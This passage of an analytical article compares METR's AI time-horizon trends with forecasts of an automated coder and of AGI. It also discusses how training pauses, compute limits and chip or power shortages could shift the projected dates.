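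This may also explain why Epoch's public index shows no similar doubling across the industry. Either Anthropic was catching up, or the fastest progress is in models that the public index doesn't cover yet. Telling these explanations apart would require the same internal scores from other companies.

According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project published a timelines update after METR's report, and Kokotajlo said that an intelligence explosion now seemed likely in 2027. His August forecasts are therefore outdated.

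### From a trend to a milestone

A forecast can be checked directly against a trend only if both concern the same quantity, as with LEAP's date for an eight-hour horizon. Checking a forecast of any other milestone requires an assumption about what level of the measured quantity would be enough to reach it.

Estimating when an automated coder will arrive from METR's time horizons requires assuming that a company's coding is sufficiently like METR's tasks, and then choosing a required horizon. Kokotajlo chose one working year, which is 9.3 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes. The horizon would reach that length in August 2028 if it doubled every 89 days, in June 2029 if it doubled every four months, and in October 2031 if it doubled every seven months (all calculated). It would have to double every 84 days to get there by mid-2028, as he forecast in April, so his forecast depends on some further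 acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic make this more plausible, but they don't show that the speed-up will keep growing.

Predicting AGI in LEAP's sense requires a much stronger assumption. AI would have to improve at a broadly similar rate in every mainly non-physical occupation, including at work that can't be graded automatically, and keep improving until it outperforms very good professionals at an acceptable cost.

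METR has found exponential trends in several other domains, though it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even if AI's horizon in the most difficult occupation were a thousand times shorter than in software, it would lag behind software by about ten doublings, or three years and four months if each doubling takes four months. The lag would be much longer only if AI improved more slowly in some kind of work.

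METR's judgement tasks might be an example of such work. If AI has produced no useful evaluations so far, there is no growth rate to extrapolate, and the first useful one could come next month or in ten years. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended work.

Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR's tasks seldom require an agent to deal with other people, use scarce resources carefully or avoid harmful mistakes. These are serious gaps when forecasting whether AI will replace managers or negotiators. But "almost nothing" is too strong for software, since success on OpenAI's real tasks has risen at a similar pace at the 50% level. The original METR paper was more careful than many people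 who cite it. Its extrapolation to month-long tasks applied only if the results generalised to real software work.

Comparing these trends with forecasts of milestones that include physical work, such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), requires a further assumption about robots, because none of the trends measures robots. Kalshi's contracts can't be checked against any capability trend because they pay out on a company's announcement.

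### What could break the trend?

All of the dates calculated above assume that growth continues, but OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. It paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and training of its latest models in September after safety incidents, according to the Associated Press.

If growth resumes at the old rate after a pause, every later date moves back by the length of the pause. A two-week pause would hardly show up on METR's chart. To move the eight-hour date from October 2026 to mid-2030, every leading developer would have to stop for more than three and a half years. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November, so the September pause didn't stop new releases for long. A lasting agreement between companies or governments to slow development could have a much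 larger effect.

Pauses could also make public measurements misleading. If companies keep improving models internally but delay releasing them, a chart of public models will flatten even though the technology hasn't slowed. The chart could also keep rising after progress has slowed, because a company can pause training and still release models it has already finished.

Limits on chips or electricity would lower the growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the recent doublings came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power stopped growing, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight, and the horizon would reach eight hours in April 2027 instead of October 2026. That is still well before any of LEAP's median dates. The same change would delay the one-year horizon of Kokotajlo's automated coder by about three years, from June 2029 to July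 2032 (calculated). The real effect could be larger, since researchers also need computing power to test new methods.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas serious enough to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the 11 weeks.
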